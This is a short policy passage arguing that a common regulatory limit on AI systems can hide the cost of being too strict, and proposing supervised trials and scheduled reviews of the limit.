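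Letting developers set their own limits is more valuable when the error is being too strict than when it is being too lax. If some developers wrongly reject a system that speeds up medical research, it may still reach the public through a company that judged its risk correctly. Under a common limit that was too strict, nobody could release it, and people might never learn what they had missed. To catch such errors, a regulator could allow small, supervised trials of systems that exceed the limit and review the limit at fixed intervals. If it reviewed the limit only in response to complaints, it would probably hear far more often from companies that found the limit too strict than from people whom a lax one had put at risk.
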